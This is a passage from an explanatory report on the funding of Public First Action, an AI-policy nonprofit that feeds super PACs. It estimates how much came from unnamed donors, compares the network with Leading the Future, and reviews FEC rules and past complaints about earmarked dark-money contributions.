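If Public First Action has obeyed Anthropic's restriction, other donors supplied all the money it passed to Defending Our Values PAC. The nonprofit has not named any of them. Outsiders' information comes from its fundraising announcements, a few remarks by its leaders and the super PACs' reports.

### What the group says it has raised

Brad Carson told the New York Times in February 2026 that his group had raised nearly $50 million, according to Transformer. In mid-April he said Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash, Axios reported. On 30 June the group announced it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that none of the new money came from Anthropic. The organisers attributed the new money to a backlash against super PACs that attack candidates who favour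 regulation.

The group does not seem to have announced a total since then. Anthropic's second gift, in July, would bring the total to at least $100 million if the June announcement was accurate and did not already count that gift.

It is unclear whether these totals cover the nonprofit alone or the super PACs too. Transformer asked a spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, about this for the February figure, but he did not answer. According to the filings, individuals gave the three super PACs at most about $250,000 in the last ten days of June, so nearly all of the $20 million must have gone to the nonprofit or been promised to it.

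The totals may also include money that donors have only promised. Carson's April figure was for cash, which suggests that most of the early money had arrived. The June announcement said only that the group had "raised" its $80 million, and political groups can use that word loosely. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Yet Claypool (2026), in *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, counted only $75.1 million in contributions to its main super PAC through March 2026. Some of the difference may have gone to affiliated groups, but some was probably promised money that had not arrived. Greg Brockman later dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026).

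Public First Action's June total could have included Anthropic's second $20 million, announced three weeks later, if the group counted promises as well as money received. No source reports this, and the organisers' talk of a backlash points to other donors.

### Estimating the unnamed share

Roughly $56 million of the $80 million, or 70 percent, came from donors whom the public cannot identify. This estimate excludes the $20 million Anthropic had given by 30 June and about $4 million from individuals who gave directly to the super PACs, which named them in FEC reports.

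The estimate assumes that the money had arrived, that Anthropic had given nothing more by then, and that the $80 million covers the whole network with each gift counted once. The last assumption matters most, because adding up the receipts of all four organisations would double-count about $23 million in transfers between them.

| What the $80 million might cover | Calculation ($ million) | Unnamed money |
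|---|---|---|
| The whole network, each gift counted once | 80 − 20 − 4 | about $56 million |
| The nonprofit alone | 80 − 20 | about $60 million |
| All four organisations' receipts, transfers counted twice | 80 − 20 − 4 − 23 | about $33 million |

Nothing suggests that the group made the mistake in the last row, but even if it did, unnamed donors would have given more than Anthropic had. If all of the $20 million from late June was promised but not yet given, each figure falls by that amount.

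A donor named in a super PAC's report may also have given to the nonprofit, and only the gift to the super PAC would be public. The money may therefore come from fewer unknown donors than these sums suggest.

Carson has described the donors in general terms, telling CNBC in July that they included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. When the network was starting up, he said it had talked to potential donors from both parties, "both in-and-out of industry", according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors*. His description fits the named donors to Public First PAC, who include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It does not show how much such people gave to the nonprofit, or whether most of its money came from a few of them.

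### How much unnamed money reached the super PACs

In April, Transformer used a different method that does not depend on the group's fundraising claims. By then, the super PACs had reported receiving about $5.5 million from Public First Action. Anthropic's restriction ruled out its gift as the source, so Transformer concluded that at least $5.5 million must have come from other donors, none of whom had publicly identified themselves.

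Applying the same reasoning to the end of September gives $26.3 million, the total of the nonprofit's known payments to super PACs. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) cites FEC filings that show the same payments to the network's own three committees. About $7.9 million of the unnamed money went to Defending Our Values PAC.

This number is firmer than the $56 million because the super PACs had to report what they received. It still relies on Anthropic's account of its restriction and on the nonprofit's compliance. The nonprofit could have spent the rest of the unnamed donors' money on lobbying and public education, or kept it in the bank.

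### The criticism and the replies

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue and wants AI companies to disclose more about their models. Transformer called it ironic that the group was itself a "dark money" vehicle, the critics' term for an organisation that pays for election work without naming its donors. It also noted that Public First Action often accuses Leading the Future of hiding its real aims, an accusation that is less convincing from a group that keeps its own donors secret.

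Transformer acknowledged that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes. AI companies' disclosures help outsiders judge whether a model is dangerous, while donor disclosure helps voters see who is trying to influence them and makes corruption easier to detect. A group can want the first without campaigning for the second and still be consistent. But the similarity is awkward, because in both cases an organisation asks the public to trust it about something outsiders cannot check.

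Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on its donors.

Michael Cohen, who gave $500,000 to Public First PAC, said the use of a nonprofit to keep some donors private "seems pretty standard". He has little to gain from that secrecy himself, because the super PAC had to name him. He said he was worried about the AI industry's political spending and wanted "to counteract as much of that as I can". Leading the Future particularly motivated him. Other donors concerned about AI safety told Curi something similar, saying they feared that industry money would frighten candidates into silence.

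Cohen is right that the practice is common, but it can still leave voters uninformed, so his answer does not address the criticism. In another case, a watchdog group filed a federal complaint in November about a new nonprofit that had given at least $26 million to several Democratic super PACs, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). That nonprofit has no reported connection with Public First Action.

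A better defence might be that employees of AI companies could face trouble at work if they openly funded a campaign to regulate their employers. Public First Action has not made this argument to Transformer. Some employees gave openly anyway, including Dillon Bowen of OpenAI and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind.

### How Leading the Future compares

Leading the Future is more open than Public First Action about where its election money comes from. It is itself a super PAC, and the $125 million that Koltai found in its network's filings came from Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz, and that firm's two founders. Both groups send money to a committee for each party, but voters can trace Leading the Future's money back to named people or companies.

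Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the midterms, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First Action's balance is not public, because FEC reports show the balances of its super PACs but not its own.

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, and Transformer believes it almost certainly has undisclosed donors too. But in that network money mostly flows from the super PAC to the nonprofit, whereas Public First Action funds super PACs. In April, Transformer found that Public First Action was the only AI-focused nonprofit of this type giving money to super PACs.

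Build American AI has also faced criticism over disclosure in its advertising. WIRED reported that it had used outside firms to recruit left-leaning influencers to promote its message. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) condemned the influencers' posts as undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram. The group campaigns against large technology companies, so its description is partisan.

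Voters also can't learn everything from Leading the Future's donor list. The Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms. Perplexity, an AI company that Transformer describes as a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a legally separate entity called Perplex AI.

The most serious complaint about Leading the Future concerns where its money goes. On 5 May the Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to act against its two affiliates, American Mission and Think Big, accusing them of paying for goods and services through shell companies to hide how they spent the money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that each committee sent more than 90 percent of its spending, over $10 million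 in total, to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centres as their official locations.

The complaint against Leading the Future's affiliates alleges that they are illegally hiding which firms made their advertisements and contacted voters. Public First Action is hiding who paid for its advertisements, though this is generally legal. The donors matter more to a voter who wants to know whose interests lie behind a candidate's support.

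### Reformers who object to both networks

Some campaign finance reformers think the comparison misses the larger problem. The Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic with OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz's founders as "Big AI", a small set of companies and people with a financial interest in how the government regulates them. It objects that their money crowds out everyone else with a stake in AI policy, including workers and independent experts. It wants to strengthen disclosure rules and overturn the legal framework that lets corporations and billionaires spend unlimited amounts on elections.

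Claypool, of the consumer group Public Citizen, makes a similar case about crypto, AI and online betting companies. He supports the DISCLOSE Act and a bill to abolish super PACs, and ultimately a constitutional amendment.

Supporters of the Public First network could reply that its donors are asking for tighter rules on their own industry. Curi notes that AI researchers' political priorities sometimes differ from those of the companies that employ them. These points answer the charge that all the industry's money serves one purpose, but not the complaint that a few wealthy people have far more say than ordinary voters. Naming every donor to Public First Action would help voters judge the network but wouldn't reduce its influence.

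### When the law can look behind a nonprofit

Federal law forbids making a political contribution in another person's name. A nonprofit may be acting as a conduit if a donor gives it money on the understanding that it will pass the money to a particular super PAC. If the nonprofit is a conduit, the super PAC must report the original donor.

Craig Holman, a lobbyist for Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that earmarking a gift in this way would break the law, but that the FEC tends to ignore violations. He said he had filed many complaints about contractors' indirect political spending and none had led to enforcement.

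Hiding the source of political contributions can lead to penalties. The FEC fined the American Conservative Union $350,000 in 2017 for helping to conceal the source of an earmarked $1.7 million contribution to a super PAC, according to a Free Beacon report quoted by NLPC, a conservative watchdog group. In 2022, the leader of a super PAC based in Puerto Rico received a 14-month prison sentence for laundering contributions through two nonprofits.

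A complaint about Georgia's 2020 Senate elections shows how hard it can be to get an investigation opened. CREW, a Washington watchdog group, filed it on behalf of Georgia voters. In the original complaint, CREW alleged that one or more unknown donors gave over $5 million to a new nonprofit, which split the money between two other nonprofits. According to CREW, about $2.7 million then reached three super PACs, including one that attacked the Republican Doug Collins and another that attacked the Democrat Jon Ossoff.

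CREW argued that the organisers had used several nonprofits so that none would appear to spend more than half its money on reportable political activity. A nonprofit that exceeded that share might have had to disclose its donors.

The FEC's lawyers recommended an investigation, but its commissioners split 3–3 in June 2024. They also split 3–3 on dismissing the complaint, then voted 6–0 to close the file, according to the FEC's *MUR #8110*.

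In a statement published by the FEC (2024), the three Republican commissioners refused to act on "drive-by analysis or mere insinuation" and said there had to be credible evidence that the donor had directed the money onwards. They pointed out that nobody knew whether most of the money had reached RightOn Issues, one of the nonprofits, before that group paid the super PACs. RightOn Issues had also received more than $2 million from unrelated donors, which made it look less like a mere channel for one person's gift.

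The FEC's lawyers thought a complaint needed much less evidence to justify an investigation. Their position seems more practical, because a donor's instructions to a nonprofit are usually private. If the FEC requires evidence of those instructions before it will investigate, it will rarely get any.

Two of the voters sued in August 2024. According to CREW, the court refused on 30 September 2026 to dismiss their claim that the commissioners had applied the wrong standard. The court has not yet decided the case. A win for the voters could make similar complaints easier to pursue.

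Even so, Public First Action would be a harder target for a complaint than the Georgia groups. It says it has raised tens of millions of dollars from a range of donors, and it runs its own lobbying and public education campaigns. A donor who gives to it without instructions, knowing that some of the money may reach a super PAC, has not obviously earmarked anything. A complaint would be much stronger if it included a letter or message in which a donor asked for the money to go to Defending Our Values PAC.

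No public FEC complaint appears to name Public First Action. There could be one the public doesn't know about, since the FEC released its documents in the Georgia case only when it closed the file.
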